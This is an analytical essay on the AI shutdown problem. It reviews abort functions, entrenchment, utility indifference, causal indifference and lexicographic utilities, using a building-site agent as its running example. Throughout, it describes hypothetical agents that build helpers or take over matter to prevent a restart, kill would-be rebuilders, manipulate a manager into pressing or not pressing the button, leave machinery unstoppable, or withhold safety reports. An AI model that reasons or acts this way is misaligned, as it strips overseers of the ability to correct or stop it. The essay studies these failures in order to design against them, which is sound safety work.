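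Caution still permits some dangerous shutdowns, because it averages over outcomes. If shutting down has a 1% chance of lowering the human's utility by 1,000 and a 99% chance of raising it by 20, the expected utility is 9.8, so the agent meets the caution requirement. A designer who considers this too risky would have to assign a greater loss to the bad outcome.

The main drawback of caution is that its definition contains the human's utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers had this function, they could build an agent to maximise it, and shutdown instructions would be much less useful. People want an off-switch partly because they may have specified their values incorrectly, and the same mistake could make a dangerous shutdown look safe. Carey and Everitt suggest attainable utility preservation as a way to encourage small or reversible effects without exact knowledge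 of human values. This is an imperfect substitute because a small effect can still be harmful. For example, leaving the load over the footpath is dangerous even though it changes nothing compared with inaction.

An agent can't always meet Carey and Everitt's ideal of ceasing to influence the world and returning control to the user in a single step. They give the example of a system running an electricity network, which may be dangerous to switch off directly. Someone else has to take over first, so the system must keep influencing the world while it arranges the handover. On the building site, the agent might lower the load and show the manager how to support the pit without it.

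### What an abort function would have to specify

An abort function, which rewards the agent for safely winding down its earlier plans, needs a way to choose between these kinds of shutdown. Let $H$ be the expected harm from what the agent leaves behind, $T$ the number of hours it keeps running after the request, and $c$ the cost of each hour. A simple abort function is

$$-(H + cT).$$

Suppose that stopping at once leaves an expected harm of 10. Lowering the load takes half an hour and leaves a harm of 1, while dismantling the building takes 72 hours and leaves none. With a penalty of $c = 1$ per hour, the three options score −10, −1.5 and −72, so the agent lowers the load and stops. It makes the same choice for any $c$ between about 0.014 and 18, so the exact value matters little here, but someone still has to supply the harm figures. That again requires a judgement about what people value,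 although a site engineer could probably estimate the risk from a hanging load without a complete theory of human values.

The function also has to limit how the agent reduces harm. Otherwise, the agent could seize the neighbouring land to keep people away from the crane, or get rid of dangerous materials in a way that $H$ does not count. The function also needs a rule for unfinished work that is neither clearly harmful nor clearly useful, such as an order for concrete that will arrive next week. The agent might cancel the order, let it arrive or leave the decision to the manager. Finally, the function has to give the agent a reason to keep its log files.

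Because an abort function also constrains the agent before the request, it can discourage plans that are safe only if the agent finishes them. An agent juggling bombs may do no damage if it never drops one, but switching it off halfway through will cause an explosion. An abort function would give the site agent a reason to use a crane whose brake holds the load when the power fails, and to keep its loads away from the footpath.

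## The incentive to make certain of staying off

Suppose the site agent has stopped its subagents and lowered the crane's load, and only has to power down. If its goal is to stay off, it may still have an incentive to do something else first, because somebody could switch it on again. In Arbital's example, the machine that takes over all matter is an extreme precaution against being switched back on.

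### A gain of less than one in a million

Let the utility be 1 if the agent stays off forever and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a plan is then the probability that the agent stays off. Suppose a plain power-down leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a restart, perhaps because a technician might flip the wrong switch. The agent could also build a machine that seizes everything anyone could use to restart it. This drastic plan leaves a restart chance of one in a billion, so it improves on the plain power-down by

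$$0.999999999 - 0.999999 = 0.000000999.$$

Most people would ignore such a small gain, but a maximiser takes it, because nothing in this utility function counts against the plan. Raising the value of staying off from 1 to a million doesn't help, because it raises the gain to 0.999. The agent also has no reason to accept a chance of one in a billion if another precaution would reduce it to one in a trillion.

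Goldstein and Robinson call this behaviour entrenchment, and say that it emerges under three assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility.
- The agent is "regular", meaning that it gives every event that could happen a probability above zero.
- The agent's utility depends only on whether it has at least reached its goal, so overshooting costs it nothing.

Their example is an agent that must make at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it is 99.999% confident of success, but it can always raise its confidence by making more or gathering more information, so it eventually competes with humanity for resources. If the goal is exactly a thousand paperclips, making extra ones would probably spoil the result, but the agent may still keep recounting those it has made. Staying off forever is an "at least" goal, because the agent always benefits from being more certain that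 it will stay off.

A designer could drop the second assumption and build an agent that gives a restart zero probability. Simply powering down would then have an expected utility of 1, which no precaution could improve. But no evidence could raise that probability. If the agent found a timer set to switch it back on in an hour, it would still consider a restart impossible and leave the timer running.

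The first assumption is the easiest to dispute. Thorstad notes that philosophers have challenged the description of artificial agents as goal-maximisers. If an agent had several goals, the others could also outweigh a tiny gain in the certainty of staying off, but $U_S$ is meant to be the agent's only goal after the button is pressed.

### Four repairs

Suppose the designer applies the 99.999% success threshold from the comment under Arbital's entry to staying off. A harmless shutdown meets the threshold, so the agent gains nothing more from the drastic plan. But the drastic plan also meets it, so the two plans tie. The tie fails Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, which requires the harmless shutdown to score highest.

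A designer could break the tie by adding limits on unwanted events. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for a range of expected results instead of the highest one. Suppose a goal concerns $d$ events, of which $k$ are wanted. If each wanted event should have a probability of at least $\alpha$ and each unwanted one a probability of at most $\beta$, the range is

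$$[\alpha, 1]^k \times [0, \beta]^{d-k}.$$

Let staying off be the wanted event, with $\alpha = 0.99999$, and let seizing other people's property be the unwanted one, with $\beta = 0.000001$. The plain power-down falls within these bounds and the drastic plan doesn't. The designer still has to list the unwanted events, and a harmful plan that involves none of them would tie with the plain power-down. But unlike an agent penalized for building subagents, this one gains nothing by searching for such a plan.

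Limiting the certainty itself works less well. Suppose the designer asks for a probability of staying off between 0.99999 and 0.9999995, and the drastic plan's probability is above that range. The agents in the paper can choose randomly between actions to bring the expected result into the range, so an agent could carry out the drastic plan with probability 0.999999 and otherwise stay on. Its overall probability of staying off would then be about 0.999999.

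Subtracting an impact penalty $\mu R$ from the agent's utility prevents the drastic plan only if the weight $\mu$ times the extra impact is greater than 0.000000999. If the plain power-down has an impact of 1 and the drastic plan has an impact of 1,000, the extra impact is 999, so $\mu$ must be more than one billionth. It must also be less than about 1, or the agent will prefer to stay on and do nothing, assuming that this has no impact and a utility of 0.

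That leaves the designer a very wide choice of weights, but a small weight would still permit minor precautions. If cutting a power cable has an extra impact of 0.5 and removes nearly all the restart risk, it takes a weight of about two millionths to keep the agent from cutting it. No weight is large enough if the agent can build its helper in a way that the impact measure doesn't detect.

**A discount for delay.** Suppose the agent's utility shrinks by a factor of 0.999 for each step it takes before powering down. If it spends one step on precautions, its expected utility is

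$$0.999 \times 0.999999999 \approx 0.998999999,$$

compared with 0.999999 for powering down at once. The delay costs about 0.001, roughly a thousand times what the precautions gain, so the agent doesn't wait.

The agent may not need to delay shutting down. If it can launch a helper in the same step as it powers down, the expected utility is 0.999999999, and a maximiser launches the helper. The helper might spend centuries taking over matter, but this doesn't lower the agent's score, since the agent was off from the start. A discount and an impact penalty would work better together, because the discount would prevent delay and the penalty would prevent the agent from launching the helper, as long as the impact measure counts what the helper does.

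The designer can score the agent only on whether it stays off during a fixed window, such as the day after the request. If a thousandth of the restart risk falls within that day, precautions can raise the agent's expected utility by at most one billionth. A strict maximiser would still pursue that gain, but it would have no reason to prevent restarts after that day.

Goldstein and Robinson think that goals with a deadline may be particularly immune to entrenchment, but they add that an agent uncertain about the time may still entrench. For example, when the site agent's clock shows the second day, the agent might take precautions against a restart in case the clock is fast and the first day isn't over.

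The window also leaves the agent with no reason under $U_S$ to prevent a later restart, including one it arranges itself. While still pursuing $U_N$, the agent could set a timer to switch it back on two days after any shutdown. If it would then resume building, the timer raises its expected task utility without lowering its utility under $U_S$. Lengthening the window to a year would make the timer less useful, but would give the agent a reason to prevent restarts throughout that year.

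### Why shutdown may be safer than other goals

Goldstein and Robinson think that shutdown-seeking agents are unlikely to entrench. An agent that has made a thousand paperclips is still running and can keep checking them, whereas one that has shut down can't do anything. A shutdown-seeking agent could therefore only entrench before its successful attempt to shut down.

They also suggest that an agent may falsely believe it has made a thousand paperclips, but may be unable to falsely believe it has shut down. They base this on Descartes' argument that anyone who is thinking can be certain of existing. If shutdown means that the agent no longer exists, a thinking agent can be certain that it hasn't shut down. It therefore has less reason to worry that it has failed to shut down without noticing.

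This argument works well for an agent that only wants to be off at some point. Suppose its button works half the time and each attempt is independent. If the agent is still on after pressing the button, it can press again. The chance that it is still on after 20 attempts is less than one in a million, and it never has to inspect the button or build a helper.

An agent that wants to stay off forever cannot tell from running now whether somebody will restart it next year. If people save an agent to disk and later resume it from the same point, it may also be unable to tell that it was ever off. An agent whose goal is to have been off once might then shut down again, although it has already succeeded.

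A failed attempt at shutdown can also leave the agent unable to try again. Goldstein and Robinson discuss an agent that, for this reason, considers disempowering humanity before its first attempt. They argue that people might stop it from achieving its goal, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable.

The restart example shows how strong this reply is. Let $f$ be the chance that people respond to the drastic plan by keeping the agent running for good. The drastic plan is better only if

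$$(1-f) \times 0.999999999 > 0.999999,$$

which requires $f$ to be less than about one in a million. An agent of roughly human ability couldn't be that confident of winning a conflict with humanity, so it would do better to power down. The reply fails for an agent powerful enough to make $f$ negligible, and the omnipotence test asks designers to assume that kind of power.

Goldstein and Robinson add that if people notice an attempt to disempower them, they can let the agent shut down. This is sensible advice, but it weakens the deterrent, because the agent risks less by attempting a takeover if people will respond by switching it off. It would have more to lose if they kept it on, although few operators would want to do that.

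### Precautions before the last step

A stopped agent cannot act, but this leaves open what it does before it stops. Conitzer worries that an agent able to shut itself down might delay while it makes major changes in the world to keep its shutdown plan from failing, or prepares backup plans in case it does fail. Soares and colleagues feared that it might also waste resources by repeatedly checking its button.

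The agent can't keep checking that it is off once it is off, but before it shuts down it can build a helper to do so. Both Arbital's matter-collecting machine and the additional AI systems that worry Conitzer could do this. The philosophical argument doesn't apply to a helper, because the helper can't tell from its own thinking whether the agent is off. It has to inspect the outside world, where it can always find more to check. If the agent gave it the goal of keeping the agent off with the highest possible probability, the helper meets all three of Goldstein and Robinson's assumptions and remains active indefinitely.

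Conitzer wants a powerful AI to shut itself down "gracefully and quickly", without influencing the world much. The designer could make speed and grace part of the objective, but would then have to specify them precisely. The designer could also give the AI an extremely simple, fast and reliable button. If the button fails only once in a million attempts, backup plans can raise the chance of success by at most one in a million. But a reliable button doesn't reduce the chance of a restart, so an agent that wants to stay off forever can still gain from a helper that makes a restart less likely.

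An AI that takes instructions in ordinary language might delay shutdown for a different reason. Conitzer imagines an AI with a standing instruction to complete all the objectives people give it. Its operators tell it to shut down quickly, and to pursue a secondary objective if it can't. The AI might postpone the shutdown until it has achieved the secondary objective as well as possible, perhaps by making major changes in the world. A better chance of staying off wouldn't prevent this, because the delay isn't meant to prevent a restart. The operators would have to remove the conflict between the instructions.

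### Temporary and permanent shutdown

Whether an agent has a reason to prevent a restart depends on whether its utility function rewards temporary or permanent shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish the two and expect them to create different incentives.

An agent that wants a temporary shutdown may first set up cyber defences to keep people from permanently disabling it while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem especially pressing if the agent has a secondary goal, such as making paperclips. Suppose resuming work would be worth 10 to the agent, and there is a 20% chance that its operators delete it while it is off. Defences that prevent the deletion are then worth 2. An agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible has a similar motive, and Goldstein and Robinson say it may be particularly likely to entrench itself.

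Some have suggested that agents seeking permanent shutdown may have less incentive to entrench themselves. Such an agent has no reason to defend itself against deletion, but it does have a reason to stop its operators from restarting it, which they may well want to do. *Mr Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a forum post proposing an AI that wants to shut itself down, says that operators who disagree with the AI's decision to turn itself off can always turn it back on, though they should think hard first. One commenter replies that if humans might restart the AI, its best strategy seems to be creating a successor to kill them all, then shutting itself down.

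A restart chance of one in a million is therefore optimistic when the off-switch is part of ordinary maintenance. If the operators have a 30% chance of restarting the agent after a plain power-down, and the drastic plan still reduces that chance to one in a billion, the gain is about 0.3, around 300,000 times as large as before. The table shows how this affects each repair, with the same impacts of 1 and 1,000, assuming that the agent can complete its precautions before it powers down.

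| Repair | Restart chance of one in a million | Restart chance of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 99.999% | Both plans meet it | Only the drastic plan meets it |
| Impact penalty | Weight must exceed one billionth | Weight must exceed about 0.0003 |
| Discount of 0.999 a step | Agent won't wait even one step | Agent will wait up to 356 steps |
| One-day window | Almost nothing to gain from precautions | Almost nothing to gain if the operators wait a day |

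The threshold now does harm because it gives the agent a reason to prefer the drastic plan. The impact penalty still leaves a fairly wide range of weights, from about 0.0003 to 0.7. The window works well if the operators are willing to leave the agent off for a day, but it still permits the timer.

Operators could also weaken the agent's motive to make certain of staying off by restarting it less often. Conitzer asks whether they would risk turning the system back on and making it a bit harder for the system to shut down. He thinks this might make sense after they have studied what happened and learned something that makes them comfortable proceeding, but that doing it immediately would defeat the purpose of the failsafe. A firm policy against hasty restarts would also weaken the motive, if the agent believed the policy.

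A designer could instead let $U_S$ equal 1 if the agent stays off until its operators restart it through an agreed procedure. An authorised restart would no longer count as a failure, so the agent would have no reason to prevent one. Only accidental or unauthorised restarts would matter, and their probability might really be close to one in a million. But before the press, while the agent is pursuing $U_N$, it has a reason to persuade the operators to restart it soon after any shutdown, and this version of $U_S$ wouldn't discourage that.

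### Destructive ways of being off

A utility function that rewards an agent for staying off forever also gives it a reason to stop in a way that nobody can reverse. Yudkowsky aims for an agent that suspends itself safely to disk, but people can resume a suspended agent. It is less likely to run again if it deletes itself, and less likely still if it also destroys every backup. The utility function therefore favours deletion over suspension, and the agent may delete log files that would help people rebuild it.

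An AI rewarded only for being off could have an incentive to harm people who might rebuild it. *AI control idea*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes giving an AI the primary objective of deleting itself. A commenter asks whether the AI would kill humans to prevent them from making another one later, or destroy the world as the most certain way to erase itself. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an agent with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population.

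Conitzer suggests telling the AI that pressing the button is the preferred way to shut down. In a utility function, this could mean that staying off is worth 1 if the agent used the button and 0.9 if it stopped in another way. If the chance of a restart after pressing the button is one in a million, the button has an expected utility of 0.999999 and a bomb at most 0.9, so the agent uses the button. If the chance is 30%, the button's expected utility falls to 0.7 and the agent prefers the bomb. The designer can fix this by lowering the value of other methods to 0.6. But an agent that launches a helper and then presses the button has stopped in the preferred way, so it still gets almost 1.

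*Mr Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* concedes that perhaps nobody yet knows how to program a shutdown goal that rules out copies, elaborate plans and destroying the world to prevent a restart, but it argues that "shut yourself down" probably still has a much simpler core than the full range of human values. A commenter on the post objects that the goal has grown from wanting to shut down to wanting to shut down in a very specific way with no drastic side effects. He thinks a designer who could instil that goal could just as well get an AI to carry out some other concrete task without killing everyone.

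The objection is right that much of the difficulty lies in the exclusions. But an agent that has to switch off, unlike one that has to build a tower, can succeed with almost no impact, so the designer can penalise nearly everything else it does.

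## Keeping the payoff from rewarding control of the button

Suppose a designer has solved all of these problems and written a perfect $U_S$, which a maximiser can satisfy only by switching off quietly. The agent still spends most of its time pursuing $U_N$, and it knows that pressing the button would replace $U_N$ with $U_S$. If it expects more utility from one function than from the other, it has a reason to influence whoever controls the button.

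### How much a shutdown should be worth

The site agent can start by getting on with the building (the default), talking the site manager out of pressing the button (blocking), or alarming the manager into pressing it (provoking). Talking to the manager takes time away from the building. If the manager presses the button, the agent shuts down and gets $c_{\text{high}}$, shortened here to $c$.

| First action | Task utility if there is no press | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
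|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | $5 + 0.5c$ |
| Blocking | 9 | 0.1 | $8.1 + 0.1c$ |
| Provoking | 9 | 0.9 | $0.9 + 0.9c$ |

Blocking beats the default if $c$ is below 7.75, and provoking beats it if $c$ is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such limits always exist. Their Theorem 1 covers any action that lowers task utility and makes a press less likely, and shows that a maximiser prefers it to the default if $c_{\text{high}}$ is low enough. Theorem 2 shows that if $c_{\text{high}}$ is high enough, a maximiser prefers any action that lowers task utility and makes a press more likely.

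The agent leaves the manager alone when $c_{\text{high}}$ is between 7.75 and 10.25, but this range shrinks as the utility lost by manipulating the manager falls. If blocking and provoking each reduce the agent's utility by $\chi$ instead of 1, the range runs from $10 - 2.25\chi$ to $10 + 0.25\chi$. When $\chi$ is 0.1, the range is only 9.775 to 10.025, and as $\chi$ approaches zero, it narrows to 10. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest setting $c_{\text{high}}$ to the highest task utility available without a press, which is 10 here.

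Setting the payoff too high could be very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do the kind of harm the button was meant to stop, so that its programmers press it.

The two theorems don't define manipulation. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might put extra effort into making a new subagent stoppable, which could reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button. This action lowers both task utility and the chance of a press, but nobody would object to it.

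### Compensating the agent for a press

A constant $c_{\text{high}}$ becomes too low or too high when the agent's prospects change. Suppose $c_{\text{high}}$ is 10 and the site agent wins the lottery, which raises the task utility of the default to 30 and of blocking to 29. Blocking is now worth $0.9 \times 29 + 0.1 \times 10 = 27.1$ and the default only 20, so the agent blocks. If a fire instead lowers the task utility of the default to 2 and of provoking to 1, provoking is worth 9.1 and the default only 6, so the agent provokes.

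Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payoff automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent gets $U_N$ if there is no press and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if there is one, where

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid o \notin \text{Press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid o \in \text{Press};\, a_1].$$

The first term gives the agent the utility it could have expected from its task without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from $U_S$. If a shutdown scores 1 on $U_S$, then $f$ is 9 after the default and 8 after blocking or provoking. Adding the 1 from shutdown brings the agent's total after a press to 10 or 9, which is what it would have expected without one.

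Since $f$ doesn't depend on the final action, it can't change which final action is best. After a press, the agent therefore behaves exactly as $U_S$ alone would require (Theorem 3). Theorem 4 covers the first action. Whether or not there is a press, the agent expects

$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid o \notin \text{Press};\, a_1],$$

so it picks the first action with the highest value of this quantity. In the example, it picks the default, because 10 is more than 9 and the chances of a press no longer matter. It won't pay even the smallest cost in task utility to change those chances.

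Theorem 5 describes the same behaviour in another way. Before the agent looks at the button, it acts exactly as if it pursued $U_N$ and believed nobody would ever press the button, although its model of the world doesn't contain this false belief.

### A coin and a mechanical arm

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show why this is a problem. The agent gets a task utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

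If the agent only watches, its expected task utility given no press is 5. If it builds the arm, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected task utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. When the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the compensating term gives the agent 10, as if the coin had landed heads.

The arm ensures that the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands favorably, but it doesn't affect how the coin lands. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which critics accuse of recommending that people "manage the news" instead of changing the facts.

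The same reasoning could lead the agent to take bad gambles. Suppose it can choose between a contract worth 100 for certain and a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying 1,000, which has an expected value of 10. If the agent first arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the ticket loses, the ticket is worth 1,000 under its formula, so it gives up the contract.

An agent without access to its button could commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people shut it down. It also has a reason to prevent button presses after good news. If its programmers tend to shut it down when it is about to do very well by $U_N$, it has an incentive to change the programmers. This could be disastrous, because the programmers may have good reason to be alarmed.

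### Machinery that doesn't stop

The compensating term also cancels the agent's reason to keep its subagents stoppable. Before compensation, a first action was worth $(1-q)v_N + q\,v_S$, where $q$ is the chance of a press and $v_N$ and $v_S$ are the expected task and shutdown utilities. With compensation, the press case is also worth $v_N$, so the total is

$$(1-q)\,v_N + q\,v_N = v_N.$$

The shutdown utility no longer affects the agent's choice. By Theorem 6, if one action has a higher $v_N$ than another, the agent prefers it, no matter how small the difference is or how much lower its $v_S$ is.

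Suppose that adding a safe halt to the heavy machinery's software lowers the site agent's task utility from 10 to 9.99. If the machinery can't halt safely, $U_S$ imposes a penalty of 1,000,000 after a press. The agent leaves out the safe halt. If the manager then presses the button, $f$ offsets the whole penalty and adds 10, so the agent ends up with 0.01 more utility than if it had included the halt.

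The clauses on subagents, copies and lasting effects therefore no longer influence the agent before the button is pressed, however carefully the designer has written them. A gap of more than 99 between $c_{\text{high}}$ and $c_{\text{low}}$ was enough to deter the agent from starting the unstoppable building program considered earlier, but no gap is large enough with compensation.

After a press, the clauses work again and the agent stops everything it still can, but by then it may have built something it can't stop.

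Soares and colleagues suspect that some form of counterfactual reasoning could fix the coin problem. They consider the machinery problem harder because the compensation causes it. An agent that behaves exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser until the button is pressed will not give up any $U_N$ to stay stoppable. Their requirement that subagents be stoppable therefore conflicts with their requirement that the agent otherwise maximise $U_N$.

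### A fixed weight for each goal

One repair scores both goals after every observation. The designer chooses a weight $p$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$U = \begin{cases}(1-p)\,U_N(a_1,o,a_2) + p\,\max_b U_S(a_1,o,b) & \text{if } o \notin \text{Press}\\[4pt] p\,U_S(a_1,o,a_2) + (1-p)\,\max_b U_N(a_1,o,b) & \text{if } o \in \text{Press.}\end{cases}$$

The terms with $\max$ give the best score the agent could have reached on its other goal after the same observation. They don't depend on the final action it takes, so the agent still shuts down after a press and works on its task otherwise. But it chooses its first action as if it would have to shut down with probability $p$, whatever the actual chance of a press.

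This solves the coin problem. If the coin lands tails, the task part of the score is 0 whether or not the arm presses the button. Building the arm is therefore only as good as watching, so even a tiny penalty for building it deters the agent.

It also gives the agent a reason to install the stop function in its machinery. Doing so costs 0.01 of task utility and avoids a shutdown penalty of 1,000,000. The agent does the work if

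$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 > (1-p) \times 0.01,$$

which holds for any $p$ above about one in a hundred million. If $p$ is zero, the formula still solves the coin problem, but the agent again leaves the stop function out.

The designer has to choose $p$ together with the scale of $U_S$, because doubling $U_S$ has much the same effect as doubling the odds of shutdown. A scale that suits everyday decisions may be too small for large ones. Suppose the agent concludes that it has to take over the world to save it, and that stoppable subagents would be more likely to fail. The task utility at stake could then outweigh an ordinary penalty for unstoppable subagents. $U_S$ would therefore have to penalise large failures to stop much more heavily than small ones.

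Another weakness is that a press can have effects of its own. The formula makes the agent indifferent to whether an observation counts as a press, but not to what the manager does while pressing. Suppose the manager also locks the crane when pressing the button. If the agent ignored the press, it could then achieve a task utility of only 4 after the default, or 3 after blocking. The task part of the score is 7 for the default and $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 3 = 8.4$ for blocking. If $U_S$ is the same for both, the agent blocks.

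### Imagining both positions of the button

Causal indifference avoids this incentive by having the agent ignore its own influence on the button. Carey and Everitt credit the idea to Jessica Taylor (2016) and write it as a search for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_N \mid \text{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_S \mid \text{do}(H=0)].$$

As before, $H=0$ is a request to shut down. The expression $\text{do}(H=1)$ means that the agent sets the request to "keep going" in its model of the world and ignores whatever would normally determine the human's choice. It then does the same with the request set to "shut down" and adds the two scores.

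In the site example, blocking and provoking no longer achieve anything, because the agent imagines each position of the button whatever it tells the manager. It picks the default, which is worth 10 in the unpressed case. The locked crane doesn't matter either, because nobody has locked it in that case.

Building the arm is equally useless, because when the agent evaluates the unpressed case, the coin still lands tails half the time and the task score stays at 5. The agent gives the heavy machinery a stop function because it also evaluates the pressed case, where leaving the function out reduces utility by 1,000,000.

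For their formal results, Carey and Everitt use a shutdown function based on the shutdown event $S$:

$$U_S = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S=0\\ -k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent loses $k$ if it or any subagent is still running. The desired policy is "shutdown instructable", meaning it is obedient and cautious and keeps the human vigilant enough to ask for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse.

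Under their Proposition 17, causal indifference makes the agent shutdown instructable for some value of $k$. The result assumes that some obedient policy exists and that, for every large enough $k$, the agent selects a cautious policy that keeps the human vigilant.

Proposition 16, on utility indifference, needs stronger assumptions. The agent must still be able to obey after taking the first action that best serves $U_N$, which fails if that action is building unstoppable machinery. Every policy must be cautious and must leave some chance of a request and some chance of no request. Even then, the proposition guarantees obedience only when the human actually asks.

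Both propositions assume that indifference keeps the human vigilant, and Carey and Everitt give a counterexample. A human is equally likely to want the agent shut down or kept on. They ask for what they want unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask for a shutdown they want. Manipulation gives the agent slightly more task reward, so agents with utility indifference and agents with causal indifference both manipulate the human. These agents then obey every request, but the human's expected utility is −1/4, which is no better than shutting the agent down.

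These agents may prevent a request as a side effect, but they don't manipulate the human to avoid one. For example, the site agent might find a crack in a wall and not mention it because writing a report would take an hour. The manager would have stopped the work if they had known. Causal indifference removes the agent's interest in what the manager asks for, but doesn't give it a reason to keep the manager informed.

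### Two negotiators and a bad bet

Another design gives the agent two internal negotiators. One pursues $U_N$ and assumes the button will stay unpressed, while the other pursues $U_S$ and assumes somebody will press it. The agent takes an action only if both agree, and otherwise falls back on a default such as doing nothing.

Neither negotiator will give anything up to influence the button, because each is already certain that the button will be in the position it wants. Each also wants the agent to read the button accurately, since a false reading could only hurt its own goal. The $U_S$ negotiator can veto machinery that doesn't stop, so it is more powerful than the corresponding term in causal indifference, which a large enough gain in $U_N$ can outweigh.

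The certainty that removes the motive for manipulation also makes the agent easy to exploit. Suppose somebody offers it a bet that pays 1 if the button stays unpressed and costs 100 if the manager presses it. The true chance of a press is 0.5, so the bet loses 49.5 on average. The $U_N$ negotiator is certain of winning 1. The $U_S$ negotiator expects to lose 100 but has no reason to object if $U_S$ doesn't count money, so the agent accepts the bet. An agent with causal indifference would accept it too, because it counts $U_N$ only when the button is unpressed.

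A designer could limit the damage by having the agent imagine a change only in the button's electronic signal, not in the manager's behaviour. The agent would then judge most bets about the manager correctly. But it would also have to imagine a manager who presses the button, sees the agent carry on and cuts the power by hand. Cutting the power would lower $U_N$, so the agent would again have a reason to keep the manager away from the button.

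Another possible fix is to add a third negotiator that has accurate beliefs and only tries to win the agent's internal bets. This might correct the agent's probabilities, but nobody has shown that the third negotiator would have no reason to influence the button.

If doing nothing satisfies $U_S$ as well as any other action, its negotiator loses nothing by vetoing all work. $U_S$ therefore has to rank some outcome above the default, so that the two sides have something to trade. Each negotiator might also try to get rid of the other before the button is pressed, because the other's veto can block what it wants.

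On a long job, the manager might press the button at any time, so the design needs a negotiator for each possible moment. Suppose an investment costs 1 in the first step and returns 10 in every later step. A negotiator certain that the button will be pressed at the second step may veto the investment, depending on whether the shutdown function counts the initial cost, which it doesn't have to do.

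### Obedience as a constraint

Carey and Everitt propose making obedience a constraint, whereas the agents so far have weighed it against their task. The agent maximises $U_N$, but may choose only among shutdown-instructable policies. If at least one exists, the agent's choice is guaranteed to be shutdown instructable (Proposition 19). Such an agent installs the stop function in its machinery however much task utility it loses, since it couldn't be obedient without one. It also has to report the crack if the manager would otherwise fail to ask for a needed shutdown.

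The policy must obey and keep the human vigilant with probability 1, because Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent would disobey in even one situation, some possible human would lose an arbitrarily large amount from that disobedience. An obedient agent that keeps the human vigilant gives the human control even if their values change, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

However, no real machine can meet such a standard exactly. If the crane's brake fails once in a billion stops, no policy that uses the crane counts as obedient. If every available policy has some such flaw, the agent has no policy to choose. The designer could lower the required probability to 0.999999, but the agent would then skip safety work whenever this saved task utility and kept the risk within one in a million.

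Vigilance, like caution, depends on the human's true utility function, so Carey and Everitt don't regard the algorithm as a complete solution. They suggest approximating vigilance with AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, agents trained to explain the consequences of their plans, and tools that detect lying by examining a system's internals. They expect some of these methods to fall short of the exact standard.

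### How large the penalty should be

A designer who keeps the penalty $k$ has to choose its size. In the proof of Proposition 17, Carey and Everitt give a bound above which $k$ is certainly large enough. If the best expected task utility is 10 and a disobedient policy fails to shut down with probability $r$ after a request, the bound is $20/r$, which is 2,000 when $r$ is 1% and 20 million when $r$ is one in a million.

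The model contains a limited number of policies, so there is a smallest chance of failure among the imperfect ones, and some finite $k$ rules them all out. On a real building site, the agent may be able to keep reducing its chance of failure without reaching zero, in which case no finite $k$ rules out every imperfect policy.

Suppose a careless version of the stop function saves 0.01 of task utility and fails one time in a million. Under causal indifference, the agent prefers the careless version if $k$ is below 10,000. If $k$ is 1,000, for example, it accepts a one-in-a-million risk of failure to save a few minutes' work.

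Suppose $k$ is 20 million, and the agent can run another test that lowers its utility from other work by 0.01 and cuts the chance of failure from one in a billion to one in a trillion. The test reduces the expected penalty by about 0.02, so the agent runs it. If the penalty were a million times larger, the agent would also run tests that reduced the risk by much less. The value of $k$ determines how much work the agent sacrifices to stay stoppable, which Soares and colleagues left open.

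Designs without a shutdown penalty can also lose a lot of value. Thornley's agents don't need a penalty because they have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can use the time to do something useful. If an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 100 in a longer run, an ordinary agent takes the longer run. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 51. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and notes that it has no upper limit, since the coin in the longer run could be worth any amount. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents would be to resist shutdown without this design.

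### Ranking obedience above the task

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that no single number is the right size for the payoff. They consider a robot that gets a bonus for obeying the human's instruction to shut down or stay on. They prove that a preference about shutdown that ignores the instruction can't work for every task, because a robot that always prefers to be on will block some shutdowns and one that always prefers to be off will cause some.

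The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain from its task by disobeying. If it can gain up to 10 from each task, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task but not for three, where disobeying could gain it 30. An infinite bonus would cover any number of tasks, but it would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8 and the robot could no longer choose between two ways of obeying.

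Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks goals the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and uses task value only to break ties. An obedient option with a task value of 5 therefore beats a disobedient one worth 1,000 but loses to an obedient one worth 8.

A robot might not learn this ranking from examples of human choices. If the examples don't record what instruction the human gave, Benavoli and colleagues expect the robot to learn whichever preference is more common, always on or always off. They recommend building the ranking into the robot and using examples only to teach it the value of tasks.

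The ranking works in their model because the robot chooses whether to be shut down, and its choice always succeeds. If the robot can only affect the probability of a successful shutdown, a strict ranking is equivalent to letting $k$ grow without limit. An option with a shutdown probability of 0.999999999 beats one with a probability of 0.999999998, however much more useful the second is. The robot would spend all its effort on tiny improvements in reliability.

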